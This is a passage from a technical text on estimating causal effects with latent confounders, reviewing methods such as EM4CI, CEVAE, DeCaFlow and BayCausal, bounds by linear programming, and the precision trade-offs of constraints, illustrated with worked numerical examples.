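The smoking and exercise examples compared models at their best possible fit. In practice, an algorithm has to find that fit, and it often also has to select part of the latent structure, such as the number of values or dimensions of a latent variable. Training methods differ in the information they require beforehand and in the score they maximize. Researchers have tested several of them on simulated data, where the true effects are known.

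### Expectation–maximization with a known graph

EM4CI, the method of Raichev and colleagues, takes three inputs: a causal graph that includes the latent variables, records of discrete observed variables, and a question about an identifiable effect. It maximizes the likelihood by expectation–maximization (EM), which repeats two steps:

1. For every record, compute the probability of each latent value under the current parameters.
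2. Treat these probabilities as fractional counts, and re-estimate every conditional probability in the model from them.

Suppose the current model gives U = 0 and U = 1 equal probability, and the values in a record have probability 0.48 if U = 1 and 0.12 if U = 0. The record is four times as probable with U = 1, so it counts as 0.8 of a record with U = 1 and 0.2 of a record with U = 0. No round of EM can lower the likelihood, but EM can get stuck at a local maximum, which is why EM4CI tries several starting points.

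EM4CI chooses k, the number of latent values, by the score

BIC = −2 · log L + p · log n

where p is the number of free parameters and n the number of records. Lower scores are better, and k, which is the same for every latent variable, rises until the score gets worse. Finitely many values are enough in principle, because any structural causal model with discrete observed variables has an equivalent whose latent variables are discrete too.

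BIC can stop adding latent values too early. Suppose the chain V1 → V2 → V3 → V4 has binary observed variables and a latent U that affects V2 and V4. If U has k values, the model has 5k + 2 parameters, so a third value adds five. With 1,000 records, BIC accepts the third value only if the log-likelihood rises by more than 17, or 0.017 nats per record. If the true U has three values but the observed probabilities almost satisfy the extra equation that a binary U imposes, EM4CI will keep the binary U. This usually does little harm when the graph is right, because an identifiable effect is then a formula in the observed probabilities, which the model still reproduces closely.

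After fitting the model, EM4CI computes the effect by deleting the factor for X. It can reuse the fitted model for any number of causal queries. The alternative is to estimate each term of the formula produced by the ID algorithm, but that formula can be unwieldy. For a chain of seven observed variables with three latent confounders, the formula for the effect of the first variable on the last requires the distribution of the last variable given all six others. EM4CI requires only the distribution of each variable given its direct causes, and was often more accurate than the formula-based approach in tests.

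The method rests on a theorem that a model with the true graph and the true observed distribution gives the correct answer to every identifiable question. This follows from the definition of "identifiable", which requires any two such models to agree on the effect. The fitted latent variables can therefore have the wrong number of values or the wrong distribution without affecting the answer. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) applies the same reasoning to continuous variables. It gives a latent confounder a standard normal distribution and calls this choice irrelevant, provided the effects are identifiable and the model is flexible enough to reproduce the observed distribution.

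The theorem doesn't help in choosing the graph. With the smoking data, EM4CI could fit both the complete graph and the front-door graph perfectly, but it would return an effect of 46 percentage points for the complete graph and 6 for the front-door graph.

A graph with only pairwise latent variables, which Raichev and colleagues regard as sufficient for answering causal questions, may be unable to meet even the condition on the observed distribution. The example of three variables that always agree shows that such a graph may be unable to reproduce the data, in which case the theorem does not apply.

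### Variational autoencoders and the ELBO

EM computes the exact probability of every latent value, which is rarely practical when the latent variables are continuous and neural networks represent their effects. A variational autoencoder approximates this step with an encoder, which takes a record and returns an approximate distribution of its latent variables. A decoder then gives the distribution of the observed variables for each latent value.

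The best-known causal version is the causal effect variational autoencoder, or CEVAE, from *Causal Effect Inference with Deep Latent-Variable Models* (Louizos, Shalit and colleagues, 2017). Its graph has a latent confounder U of treatment X and outcome Y, an arrow X → Y, and observed proxies W that carry noisy information about U. For example, medical records rarely contain a patient's socio-economic status, but zip code and job type partly reveal it.

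CEVAE takes records of W, X and Y and maximizes the evidence lower bound (ELBO). For one record, this is

ELBO = E_q[log p(w | u) + log p(x | u) + log p(y | x, u)] − D(q(u | w, x, y) ‖ p(u))

where q is the encoder's distribution and p(u) is a fixed prior, normally a standard normal distribution. The first part is higher when the latent values reconstruct the record well. The second part is a penalty that grows as the encoder's distribution moves away from the prior. The name comes from the identity

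log p(w, x, y) = ELBO + D(q(u | w, x, y) ‖ p(u | w, x, y))

The divergence on the right cannot be negative, so the ELBO never exceeds the log-likelihood. The two are equal only if the encoder is exact. A model with a slightly worse likelihood can therefore have a higher ELBO if its latent variable is easier for the encoder to approximate.

After training, CEVAE estimates the effect by averaging the decoder's predictions over the prior:

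P(y | do(x)) ≈ ∫ p(y | x, u) · p(u) du

EM4CI's theorem does not cover this estimate. If U can take any form, the effect of X on Y is not identifiable in CEVAE's graph, with or without proxies, so the estimate depends on what the modeller assumes about U.

Louizos and colleagues prove that CEVAE gives the right effect if it recovers the joint distribution of the latent and observed variables. Rissanen and Marttinen (2021), in *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation with Deep Latent Variable Models*, object that recovering that distribution is, strictly speaking, impossible, because models with different latent variables can produce the same observed data. They ask instead whether the estimated effect approaches the true one as the sample grows, whatever the latent variable represents. They also warn against using CEVAE when the measured variables are the confounders, because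 the same observed distribution can then imply a completely different effect.

### The case in which CEVAE provably works

Rissanen and Marttinen began with linear data, one normally distributed confounder and two proxies. An invented example shows why the effect can be recovered. Let U and all noise terms be independent with variance one, and let

W₁ = U + e₁ and W₂ = U + e₂

X = U + e_X

Y = X + U + e_Y

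The true effect of X on Y is 1. Regressing Y on X alone gives 1.5. Adding both proxies to the regression lowers this only to 1.25, because they measure U imperfectly. The statisticians' solution, which goes back to Kuroki and Pearl, uses the proxies to work out how much of the covariance between X and Y comes from U:

effect = [cov(X, Y) · cov(W₁, W₂) − cov(W₂, Y) · cov(W₁, X)] / [var(X) · cov(W₁, W₂) − cov(W₁, X) · cov(W₂, X)]

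Here this is (3 × 1 − 2 × 1) / (2 × 1 − 1 × 1) = 1.

Rissanen and Marttinen prove that a linear CEVAE with one latent dimension also finds the right effect, given unlimited data and the global maximum of the ELBO:

1. In this model, the exact distribution of U given a record is normal, and its mean is a linear function of the record. A linear encoder can match it, so the maximum of the ELBO is also the maximum of the likelihood.
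2. The model can represent the true distribution, so at the maximum it reproduces all the observed covariances.
3. The formula above holds inside the fitted model as well, and the same covariances give the same effect.

In simulations with ten datasets for each sample size, the estimates approached the truth with more data, as expected. The estimates of a much more flexible CEVAE, with three-layer networks and ten latent dimensions, were less accurate but also approached the truth. Using neural networks to model linear relationships did not by itself prevent this.

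### A redundant latent dimension, or the wrong kind of latent variable

The proof requires exactly one latent dimension. Suppose the fitted model for the invented example has two, U₁ and U₂, both with variance one. The proxies depend on U₁ as before, but now

X = U₁ + 0.8 · U₂ + e_X

Y = 2 · U₁ + 1.25 · U₂ + e_Y

with noise variances of 0.36 and 0.4375. X has no effect on Y at all, yet every variance and covariance of the observed variables is the same as in the true model. Other coefficients give a perfect fit with any other effect, positive or negative. The ELBO cannot separate these models either. A standard encoder treats the latent dimensions as uncorrelated within each record, but rotating U₁ and U₂ makes them so without changing the observed distribution or the effect. The ELBO then equals the log-likelihood in every case.

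Rissanen and Marttinen found such a solution in practice. They trained a linear CEVAE with one redundant latent dimension from a hand-picked starting point, and it converged to a wrong effect. Its ELBO was indistinguishable from that of a model with the right effect. One latent dimension reconstructed the proxies, while the other helped reconstruct X and Y.

From random starting points this happened only rarely, and it never happened with the flexible version. The reason is posterior collapse, a usually unwanted effect in variational autoencoders where training leaves some latent dimensions unused. All ten flexible models examined, each trained on 20,000 records, used only one of their ten dimensions. When the researchers discouraged collapse in a ten-dimensional linear model, by keeping the penalty for departing from the prior small at first, the estimates from twenty training runs drifted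 to more or less random values. A one-dimensional model trained the same way gave the right effect. The good results therefore depended on a side effect of the optimization, because the ELBO itself does not favour the right answer.

Giving the latent variable the wrong distribution caused a more systematic error. Rissanen and Marttinen generated data in which the confounder, two proxies, the treatment and the outcome were all binary. CEVAE with its usual Gaussian latent variable gave reasonable estimates, but they did not converge to the true effect as the sample grew. An analytical method that assumed a binary confounder did converge. A CEVAE with a binary latent variable could also converge, although it sometimes got stuck in local optima.

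The number of parameters may explain this failure. With a binary U, the model has 11 parameters for the 15 free probabilities of the four observed variables, so it can fit only some probability tables. These restrictions usually determine the effect. A continuous latent variable with flexible networks can imitate a discrete one with many values, which removes the restrictions and allows models with different effects to fit the same table. The researchers saw the same failure on Twins, a dataset based on real birth records, in which the confounder is categorical.

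The claim that a latent confounder's distribution is irrelevant applies only to effects that the graph alone identifies. In CEVAE's graph, identifying the effect depends on the assumed form of U, so a mistake in that form carries over into the estimated effect.

### Noisy and repeated proxies

An extra latent dimension can be harmful, but leaving it out can be worse. Rissanen and Marttinen added a third proxy of pure, high-variance noise to their linear data, then rotated the three proxies so that each one mixed signal and noise. A CEVAE with one latent dimension gave the wrong effect, presumably because it could raise the ELBO most by reconstructing the noise. A second dimension let the model also represent the confounder, and the estimate became correct. The true confounder had only one dimension, so knowing this would not have been enough to choose the right model.

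Duplicate proxies caused a different failure. If the data contain exact copies of W₁ and W₂, the ELBO has no maximum. A simplified version of the researchers' proof shows this for one proxy. In it, one latent dimension represents W₁ with a small error s in both the encoder and the decoder. As s shrinks, the reconstruction of W₁ adds log(1/s) to the ELBO and the penalty for leaving the prior subtracts log(1/s), so the two cancel. A copy of W₁ adds another log(1/s) without increasing the penalty, so the ELBO grows without limit.

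The latent variable then becomes a copy of the proxies, and CEVAE adjusts for the proxies as if they were the confounder. In the invented example, it would return 1.25 instead of 1. Exact copies are unusual in real data, but the estimates went to the same wrong value when the researchers added a little noise to the copies. Any strong correlation among proxies not caused by the confounder could have a similar effect.

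Giving the proxies less weight in the ELBO can correct this. With 20,000 records, Rissanen and Marttinen multiplied the proxies' reconstruction term by various factors:

- Near 1, CEVAE adjusted for the proxies directly.
- At 0.5, which cancels the duplication, the estimate jumped to the true effect.
- Below that, it became wrong again.
- At 0, CEVAE ignored the proxies and returned the plain association between X and Y.

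Choosing the factor requires knowing how much redundant information the proxies contain, or knowing the effect.

Two more realistic datasets gave similar results. The first came from a study of 747 premature infants. The researchers used one of its 25 covariates as the hidden confounder and the others as proxies. CEVAE again converged to direct adjustment for the proxies, and no weight gave consistently correct estimates. Nobody knows whether the effect is identifiable in these data, so this is weaker evidence than the simulations.

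In the second dataset, the proxies were artificial images of handwritten digits, plus one simple numerical proxy. With full weight on the images, the estimates were still changing after 500 passes through the data. A weight of 0.05 gave an estimate almost equal to the true effect, but weights of 0.1 and 0.01 did not.

### Flow-based models

A normalizing flow is an invertible function that turns simple noise into data. A causal flow computes each variable from its parents and its own noise term. Running the function backwards recovers the noise e from a record v, which gives the exact log-likelihood:

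log p(v) = log p(e) + log |det(∂e/∂v)|

The last term corrects for how much the function stretches or compresses the space around v. A flow without latent confounders can be trained by maximizing the likelihood directly, without the lower bound that a variational autoencoder uses.

Exact likelihoods can still be computed if the confounder takes only a few values. *Controlling for discrete unmeasured confounding in nonlinear causal models* (2024) starts from noise drawn from a mixture of normal distributions, one for each value of the confounder, and allows only transformations that run from cause to effect. It suggests that exact likelihoods are critical for precise causal estimates. But exact likelihoods cannot remove the ambiguity of the redundant latent dimension, because the models in that case had the same likelihood as well as the same ELBO.

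*DeCaFlow* (Almodóvar, Javaloy and colleagues, 2025) handles continuous latent confounders by combining a causal flow with variational inference, the kind of approximation that CEVAE uses. The model needs continuous data and the causal graph. After training once on a dataset, it can answer many questions about interventions and counterfactuals, including what would have happened to a particular patient under another treatment. The researchers show that it correctly estimates every effect that do-calculus identifies, and that suitable proxies extend this to some effects that do-calculus cannot identify. It outperformed earlier methods in their tests, which included a gene network with three latent confounders, dozens of observed variables and hundreds of causal questions.

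Which proxies are suitable depends on their place in the graph. Proximal inference, the standard approach, uses one kind of proxy related to the treatment and another related to the outcome. *Coupling Generative Modeling and an Autoencoder with the Causal Bridge* (Meng, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses them to find a causal bridge, a function b(W₂, X) whose average given X and W₁ equals the average of Y given X and W₁. In the invented example, b = X + W₂ works because W₂ and U have the same average given X and W₁. Setting X to x and averaging b over everyone gives x, so the effect is 1, and the calculation doesn't require the distribution of U. Meng and colleagues train the bridge together with an autoencoder that also reconstructs the treatment and its proxy, which makes the method similar to CEVAE.

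*ProximalFM* (2026) trains a network on simulated datasets from randomly generated causal models, for which the true effects are known. The functions and noise vary between datasets, but the basic arrangement of confounder and proxies is always the same. Training therefore includes no cases in which this latent structure is wrong.

### A comparison with most variables hidden

Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these tests of flows with hidden variables in *CausalProfiler*. They generated 500 random linear models with 10 to 15 variables each and drew 1,000 records from each model. They then hid 60% of the variables and used each method to estimate five average treatment effects per model.

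DeCaFlow was given the full graph, including the hidden variables. The other two methods, CausalNF (a causal flow) and DCM (which uses diffusion models), assume that there are no latent confounders. The table gives squared errors.

| Variables hidden | Method | Mean error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | CausalNF | 0.55 | 14.2 |
| None | DCM | 0.08 | 2.9 |
| 60% | CausalNF | 2.7 trillion | 1,225 trillion |
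| 60% | DCM | 0.56 | 17.2 |
| 60% | DeCaFlow | 0.34 | 5.9 |

CausalNF's very large mean error comes from a few models. Only 14 of the 500 had an error above 1,000, and the worst one accounts for about 92% of the mean. A box plot of CausalNF's errors, which leaves out such extremes, looks unremarkable.

Numerical instability in the flow probably explains the size of CausalNF's extreme errors, though hidden confounders may have triggered them. Panayiotou and colleagues attribute the errors to the violated assumption and expect that DCM would eventually produce some too. But DCM makes the same assumption, and its largest error in the same setting was 17.

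The comparison between DeCaFlow and DCM is more informative. Modelling the hidden variables reduced the mean error by about 40%, from 0.56 to 0.34, which is a modest gain for a method that was given the true latent structure. The researchers did not restrict the test to identifiable effects, so some of DeCaFlow's remaining error may be unavoidable. They also did not test DeCaFlow with a wrong graph.

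### Learning the graph together with the latent confounders

Some methods need only the data and learn the graph themselves. *Causal Reasoning in the Presence of Latent Confounders via Neural ADMG Learning* (Ashman, Ma and colleagues, 2023) represents the graph by two tables of zeros and ones, one for arrows and one for double-headed edges. Each double-headed edge becomes a latent variable with two observed children. The method maximizes an ELBO that treats the graph as one more unknown. For the graph alone, it has the form

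ELBO = E_q(G)[log p(data | G)] − D(q(G) ‖ p(G))

where q(G) is an approximate probability distribution over graphs and p(G) is the prior. Another variational approximation handles the latent variables. The output is a distribution over graphs, along with fitted functions from which one can compute causal effects.

Many graphs can produce the same distribution, so the method needs assumptions to tell them apart. It assumes that each variable is the sum of noise and the separate effects of its observed and latent causes. Two variables then share a latent cause, with no arrow between them, exactly when their residuals stay dependent no matter which functions of the other variables are subtracted.

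The method also assumes that every latent variable confounds a pair of observed variables with no arrow between them. This severely restricts its use for estimating treatment effects. If a drug affects recovery and the patient's unmeasured health influences both, the true graph has an arrow and a latent confounder on the same pair, and the method would have to leave one of them out. Ashman and colleagues found some constraints that pairwise latent variables impose in linear models with non-Gaussian noise, but could not derive any for nonlinear models.

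Jin, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Causal Discovery with Cycles and Latent Confounders*, allow an arrow and a latent confounder on the same pair of variables, and even feedback loops, as long as no two loops share a variable. Their method, BayCausal, assumes a linear model:

V = B · V + L · C + E

V contains the observed variables, C the latent confounders and E the noise. B holds the effects of observed variables on one another, and L the effects of the confounders. BayCausal samples from the probability distribution of models given the data, instead of maximizing a score. It adds and removes confounders as it samples, so it also estimates how many there are.

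The key assumption is that the confounders are normally distributed and the noise terms are not. The non-Gaussian part of the data then determines B. Subtracting B · V from V leaves L · C + E, and the remaining covariances between variables reveal L, under further assumptions about how many variables each confounder affects. Jin and colleagues argue that a confounder often combines many small influences, which would make it approximately normal. That is plausible for socio-economic status, but a single gene that a patient either has or lacks is not normally distributed, so the proof does not cover it.

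Both methods can report a single graph even when conditional independences alone would leave many candidates. An assumption about the shape of the latent variables' effects or distributions determines which graph they report, and a good fit does not confirm that assumption.

### Deep causal models with a misspecified graph

Rahman and colleagues tested how well their method for finding the mechanisms behind a system failure works when its neural causal models use a wrong graph. No model fits perfectly with finite data, so the method ranks each variable by how much misfit remains when its mechanism is held fixed.

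The researchers first worked out in theory what happens when the graph is wrong. Extra edges give the model more ways to fit the data, so it may need fewer changes in mechanisms than actually occurred. Missing edges have the opposite effect, and if too many are missing, no set of changes can reproduce the data. In one of their examples, the mechanisms of W and X changed. If the graph has too few edges, Z is also wrongly identified as changed. If it has too many, a change in W alone can explain the data.

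The experiment used 100 simulated datasets with six observed variables, four strong latent confounders and three changed mechanisms. It varied only the graph given to the model, and measured how often the three variables with changed mechanisms took the top three places.

| Graph given to the model | Fully correct rankings |
|---|---|
| Correct | 88% and 84% (two runs) |
| 50% false arrows and double-headed edges added | 84% |
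| Half of the double-headed edges deleted | 87% |
| Half of the arrows and half of the double-headed edges deleted | 76% |

Only the last result differed significantly from the correct graph's, and it still beat the best competing method's 65%. Deleting arrows often leaves the model unable to reproduce the data, because it then has to generate a variable without some of its causes.

Deleting half of the latent confounders surprisingly made no measurable difference. But the task was to rank variables, and a ranking can stay correct despite errors that would make an effect estimate badly wrong. In the exercise example, leaving out the latent confounder barely changed the fit but made the estimated effect 60% too large. The scoring was also lenient because it took the number of changed mechanisms as known, so flagging too many variables would not lower a model's score as long as the correct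 three ranked first.

Rahman and colleagues also applied the method to two online-shop applications without giving it the true graph. They drew an arrow from every recorded service to the one under test and added a single latent variable that influenced all of them. Without this latent variable, the graph would have implied that the other services were independent, which the data contradicted. The method ranked the faulty service first in 88% of 125 failures in one application and 78% of 125 in the other. The best alternatives ranked it first in 75% and 71%, although the difference in the second application was not statistically significant.

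## What latent variables cost in precision, and what constraints gain

Allowing for a latent confounder protects a causal estimate against bias but usually makes it less precise. Part of the imprecision is sampling error, which roughly halves when the number of records quadruples. The rest arises when even the complete observed distribution does not determine the effect. The data can then only give bounds on the effect, and more records of the same variables cannot narrow those bounds to a single value. Constraints usually make estimates more precise, because a model that rules out more distributions leaves less to estimate from the data.

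### One question about the chain, three answers

In the chain V1 → V2 → V3 → V4, V1 and V3 are successive treatments, and V2 and V4 are the outcomes that follow them. Suppose a hospital wants to know P(V4 = 1 | do(V3 = 1)), the recovery rate if every patient received the second treatment. Half of the patients improve after the first treatment (V2 = 1). Doctors give the second treatment to 80% of those who improved and to 20% of the rest. V1 turns out to be unrelated to everything else, and the recovery rates are:

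| | No second treatment | Second treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Not improved | 20% | 50% |
| Improved | 40% | 70% |

The answer depends on where the latent variable U acts:

| U acts on | Method | Recovery rate if everyone gets the second treatment |
|---|---|---|
| No variable, V1 and V2, or V2 and V3 | Conditional probability given V3 | 66% |
| V2 and V4 | Adjustment for V2 | 60% |
| V3 and V4 | Bounds only | 56% to 76% |

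In the first row, nothing confounds V3 and V4, so the right answer is the recovery rate among treated patients. Since 80% of them had improved, this rate is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%. If U acts on V2 and V4, healthier patients are more likely to recover and also more likely to improve, which makes them more likely to get the second treatment. Averaging over all patients' values of V2 removes this confounding and gives 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 50% = 60%. If U acts on V3 and V4, no observed variable blocks the confounding path.

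These data rule out the graphs in the first row, because recovery depends on V2 among patients with the same V3. The other two graphs fit perfectly, so whether the hospital reports a single number or a 20-point range depends on an assumption about U.

Adjustment has a price of its own. Suppose recovery depended only on the second treatment, with a rate p among those who get it. Both the conditional probability and the adjusted average would then be correct, but with n records their variances would be:

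conditional: p(1 − p) / n · (1 / 0.5) = 2 · p(1 − p) / n

adjusted: p(1 − p) / n · (0.5² / 0.4 + 0.5² / 0.1) = 3.125 · p(1 − p) / n

Treated patients who had not improved make up only 10% of the records, but the adjusted average gives them half the total weight. A hospital that allows for a confounder of V2 and V4 when none exists therefore needs 56% more records to reach the same precision.

### Computing bounds by linear programming

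When U acts on V3 and V4, V2 is an instrument for the effect of V3 on V4. As in the example of the phone calls and letters, let r(i, j) be the share of patients with response function i for V3 and j for V4. The recovery rate under do(V3 = 1) is the sum of r(i, j) over the eight pairs in which j gives V4 = 1 when V3 = 1. The data do not determine the 16 shares, but they restrict them:

r(i, j) ≥ 0

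Σ r(i, j) = P(V3 = x, V4 = y | V2 = z) for every x, y and z

The sum covers the pairs that produce V3 = x and V4 = y when V2 = z. The recovery rate and the restrictions are all linear in the shares, so linear programming finds the smallest and largest possible recovery rates exactly.

The result is easy to check by hand in this example. Among patients with V2 = 1, 56% got the second treatment and recovered, and 24% got it and did not recover. The remaining 20% did not get it, and we don't know how they would have responded. The rate must therefore lie between 56% and 76%. Patients with V2 = 0 give a wider range of 10% to 90%, which doesn't narrow the first. If the hospital ignored V2, the range would be 33% to 83%.

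Bounds can still answer a practical question. Minimizing and maximizing the difference between the two recovery rates shows that the second treatment raises the recovery rate by 20 to 60 percentage points, so it helps even in the worst case.

Like the algorithm that finds every constraint, this method suits small districts with a single latent variable. With several independent latent variables, the shares become products of unknown probabilities, so the problem is no longer linear. *Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* instead trains neural causal models to minimize or maximize the effect, with a penalty that keeps their observed distribution close to the data. If the training stops short of the true extremes, the bounds are too narrow.

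### Which part of the range more data can remove

With a finite sample, the bounds themselves are uncertain. The same paper separates this uncertainty from the width of the bounds by considering every distribution of the observed variables that is plausible given the sample. Each has its own bounds, and the effects that lie within all of them form an inner range. If the true distribution is among the plausible ones, this inner range lies inside the true bounds, so more records of the same variables cannot rule it out. A larger sample may rule out effects that lie within only some of the bounds.

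The paper's test of wrong graphs shows how much of the interval's width would remain however much data was collected. Each unnecessary arrow from an instrument to Y disqualifies that instrument.

| Graph | Valid instruments | Range that more data cannot remove | Width of this range | Extra width that more data might remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 0.11 to 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| One needless arrow | 1 | −0.16 to 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
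| Two needless arrows | 0 | −0.32 to 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.06 |

Only the correct graph would let a large enough sample establish that the effect is positive. With either wrong graph, the part of the range that remains at any sample size contains zero.

An application to survey data on 92,000 families gave a similar result. It estimated what share of mothers would work if all of them had more than two children. With 1,000 families and no instrument, the inner range was 20% to 87%. With all 92,000 families it was 14% to 87%, slightly wider because the larger sample located the true bounds more accurately. Adding an instrument to the sample of 1,000 narrowed the range to between 32% and 77%. The instrument was whether the first two children have the same sex, since parents of two boys or two girls are more likely to have a third child. Adding this one variable was therefore more useful than adding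 91,000 families, though the range was still too wide to show whether larger families reduce mothers' employment.

### When the wrong model is more accurate

The exercise example has a different trade-off, because its linear model identifies the effect once it includes the confounder. The plain chain ignores motivation and estimates the effect of exercise on fitness as 0.8 instead of 0.5. Using the doctor's encouragement as an instrument removes this bias but greatly increases the sampling error. With n records, the large-sample standard errors are:

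plain chain: √(0.91 / n)

instrument: √(1 / (0.1² · n)) = 10 / √n

In these formulas, 0.91 is the variance of fitness given exercise, 1 is the variance of the error e_Y, and 0.1 is the coefficient of encouragement. With 1,000 records, the standard error is about 0.03 for the plain chain and 0.32 for the instrument. A typical 95% confidence interval from the plain chain runs from 0.74 to 0.86, far from the true value. A typical interval from the instrument runs from −0.12 to 1.12, which includes the true value but also zero.

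Mean squared error combines the two problems by adding the squared bias to the variance. The two models are equally accurate when

0.3² + 0.91 / n = 100 / n

which gives n = 99.09 / 0.09, or about 1,100 records. Below that number, the model without the confounder is more accurate on average, even though its confidence interval almost never contains the truth.

This calculation is a large-sample approximation. The instrumental estimate divides by the sample covariance of encouragement and exercise, which is occasionally close to zero, so a few samples produce very large errors. The estimator's mean squared error is infinite at any sample size, so the threshold of 1,100 describes typical samples.

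The threshold rises quickly as the instrument gets weaker. The table compares it with the sample size at which BIC starts to prefer the model with the confounder, ignoring chance fluctuations in the fit:

| Coefficient of encouragement | Records needed for the instrumental estimate to be more accurate | Records needed for BIC to include the confounder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34 | 150 |
| 0.1 | 1,100 | 9,100 |
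| 0.01 | 111,000 | 1.4 million |

With a coefficient of 0.1 and between 1,100 and 9,100 records, BIC tends to choose the model with the less accurate causal estimate, because BIC responds only to the misfit, which is tiny.

### What EM4CI gains from the graph

In large graphs, true constraints can reduce error more than thousands of extra records would. Raichev and colleagues compared EM4CI with a plug-in method, which inserts observed frequencies into the formula from the ID algorithm. The table gives the average absolute error of the estimated probabilities.

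| Network | Records | EM4CI | Plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial graph with 45 observed variables | 1,000 | 0.0097 | 0.1510 |
| Artificial graph with 45 observed variables | 10,000 | 0.0026 | 0.1561 |
| Printer troubleshooting | 1,000 | 0.0113 | 0.2674 |
| Printer troubleshooting | 10,000 | 0.0008 | 0.2894 |
| Intensive-care monitoring | 1,000 | 0.0076 | 0.0190 |
| Intensive-care monitoring | 10,000 | 0.0043 | 0.0075 |

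In the first two networks, using ten times as many records did not improve the plug-in estimates. With 45 variables of four values each, most of the combinations in the unwieldy formula never occur in the data. EM4CI avoids this problem by using the constraints of the graph. It also keeps the number of latent values small, which reduces the variance further.

The advantage disappears in small graphs. Raichev and colleagues also tested eight small graphs with binary observed variables, and with 1,000 records the plug-in method was more accurate on five of them. EM4CI gave every latent variable two values, although the true number was ten. This may have reduced its accuracy, but the simpler explanation is that short formulas leave little for the constraints to improve. Because EM4CI always received the correct graph, the comparison measures the benefit of true constraints without testing the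 harm from false ones.

### How far a Verma constraint can reduce the variance

Statisticians have long known how to use ordinary conditional independences to lower an estimate's variance. Verma constraints are harder to use because they hold only after reweighting. *Toward a Semiparametric Efficiency Theory under Equality Constraints in Nested Markov Models* (Nabi, Guo and Liu, 2026) derives the smallest large-sample variance that regular estimators can achieve under a single Verma constraint.

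In the chain with U on V2 and V4, the gain comes from combining two estimates of the same probability. If V1 affects V2, the reweighted probability of V4 in the Verma constraint equals P(v4 | do(v3)) for both V1 = 0 and V1 = 1, so each group of patients provides a separate estimate. Suppose the estimates have standard errors of 4 and 8 percentage points. A simple average has a standard error of 4.5 points, worse than the better estimate alone. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance gives weights of 80% and 20% and lowers the standard error to 3.6 points.

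Such weighting does not always use all the information in the constraint. If V4 has many values, the constraint applies to its whole distribution, not just its average. Nabi and colleagues therefore rewrite the constraint as a collection of weighted covariances that must all be zero. Each covariance gives a function of the data whose average is known to be zero. If such a function is correlated with an estimate's error, subtracting the right multiple of it removes part of that error.

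They prove that a single Verma constraint provides no other functions of this kind, which determines the lowest possible variance. For several constraints, they list such functions but have not proved in general that the list is complete. An incomplete list is still usable because it never increases the variance in large samples.

This holds only if the constraint is true. In the earlier example where V1 also affects V4 directly, the reweighted probability is 60% for V1 = 0 and 65% for V1 = 1, and half of the patients have each value. The correct recovery rate is then 62.5%, but the weights of 80% and 20% give 61%, which is 1.5 points too low. The standard error stays at 3.6 points because it is calculated as if both groups estimate the same number. More records would shrink the standard error but would not remove the bias.

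### Limiting the strength of the confounding

Bounds from linear programming allow for confounding of any strength, which is often implausible. Sensitivity analysis instead measures how the estimate changes as the assumed confounding gets stronger. *Exploiting independence constraints for efficient estimation of bounds on causal effects* (Chang, Miles and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses a model with one parameter, γ. For a binary outcome, γ is the difference in log-odds of recovery if given the drug between patients who did not take it and otherwise similar patients who did. If γ is zero, there is no unmeasured confounding.

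In the earlier example, half of all patients take a drug and 80% of them recover. The recovery rate if everyone took it could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. If γ = −1, the odds of recovery on the drug are 4 to 1 for the patients who took it but about 1.5 to 1 for the others, so 60% of the others would recover on it and the overall rate would be 70%. If γ = 1, the overall rate would be 86%. A researcher willing to assume that γ lies between −1 and 1 can therefore narrow the range from 40%–90% to 70%–86%, but cannot use the data to confirm that assumption.

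Each of these values also has sampling error, which Chang and colleagues reduce by using independences among the measured covariates as constraints. They simulated 500 datasets of 500 records for each setting. With γ = 0, using true independences lowered the estimated variance by 20% in one simulated system and by 32% in another. However, the estimates' average distance from the correct value did not fall. It went from 0.043 to 0.046 in the first system and from 0.050 to 0.052 in the second. Using a constraint requires estimating additional quantities, and in a small sample the noise this adds can cancel the gain.

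In a third system, imposing independences that did not hold also lowered the estimated variance by 22% at γ = −2, but raised the average error from 0.05 to 0.19. Choosing between the estimates by standard error alone would have meant choosing the less accurate one.

Comparing the estimates with and without the constraints can reveal such a problem, but only if the unconstrained estimate is reasonably precise. Chang and colleagues made this comparison with data on 299 heart-failure patients, using 29 independences they learned from the same data. At γ = 0, weak pumping by the heart raised the estimated risk of death by 26 percentage points without the constraints and by 35 points with them. The 9-point difference was not statistically significant, but the unconstrained estimate had a standard error of about 16 points, so this is weak evidence that the constraints are true.

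### Keeping several graphs in play

If no single graph is clearly right, researchers can combine the estimates from several. Bhattacharya, Ocelli and Westling (2026), in *Robust Weighted Triangulation of Causal Effects Under Model Uncertainty*, give each model a weight that depends on how well it passes a test of its assumptions. For model k, let β_k measure the violation of a constraint, so that zero is a perfect pass. The weight is

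w_k = exp(−(β_k / a)²) / Σ_j exp(−(β_j / a)²)

where a determines how strictly the method punishes violations. The test for each model uses an additional variable that influences the treatment, and it requires assumptions about the order of the variables and a form of faithfulness.

Only one of the models has to be correct and testable. If there are m wrong models and ε is the smallest violation among them, the bias of the combined estimate is at most the largest bias of any model divided by

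1 + exp(ε² / a²) / m

With a = 0.1, ε = 0.2 and two wrong models, the divisor is about 28. But weakly violated constraints are still a problem. In the exercise example, the plain chain violates its constraint by only 0.032. Even if the model with the confounder were weighted as if it passed perfectly, the chain would get a weight of 47%, and the combined estimate would be 0.64 instead of 0.5. More data would not change this unless a became smaller, and a smaller a makes the estimate less stable.

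Bhattacharya and colleagues used the method to estimate the effect of high blood glucose on coronary heart disease in data from the Framingham Heart Study. They deliberately adjusted for only one confounder, sex. Backdoor adjustment gave an increase of 8.6 percentage points and received 48% of the weight in the combined estimate. The front-door formula gave 1.1 points and received 52%. An instrumental estimate was implausibly large and received almost no weight. The combined estimate was 4.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 6.2.

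That interval contains neither of the two estimates that make up the average. If one of the two models is exactly right, the combined estimate averages a good estimate with a bad one, and the interval does not reflect their disagreement. When the researchers adjusted for more confounders, such as age, the backdoor estimate fell to about 5 points, so in this case the combined estimate may have been close to the truth.

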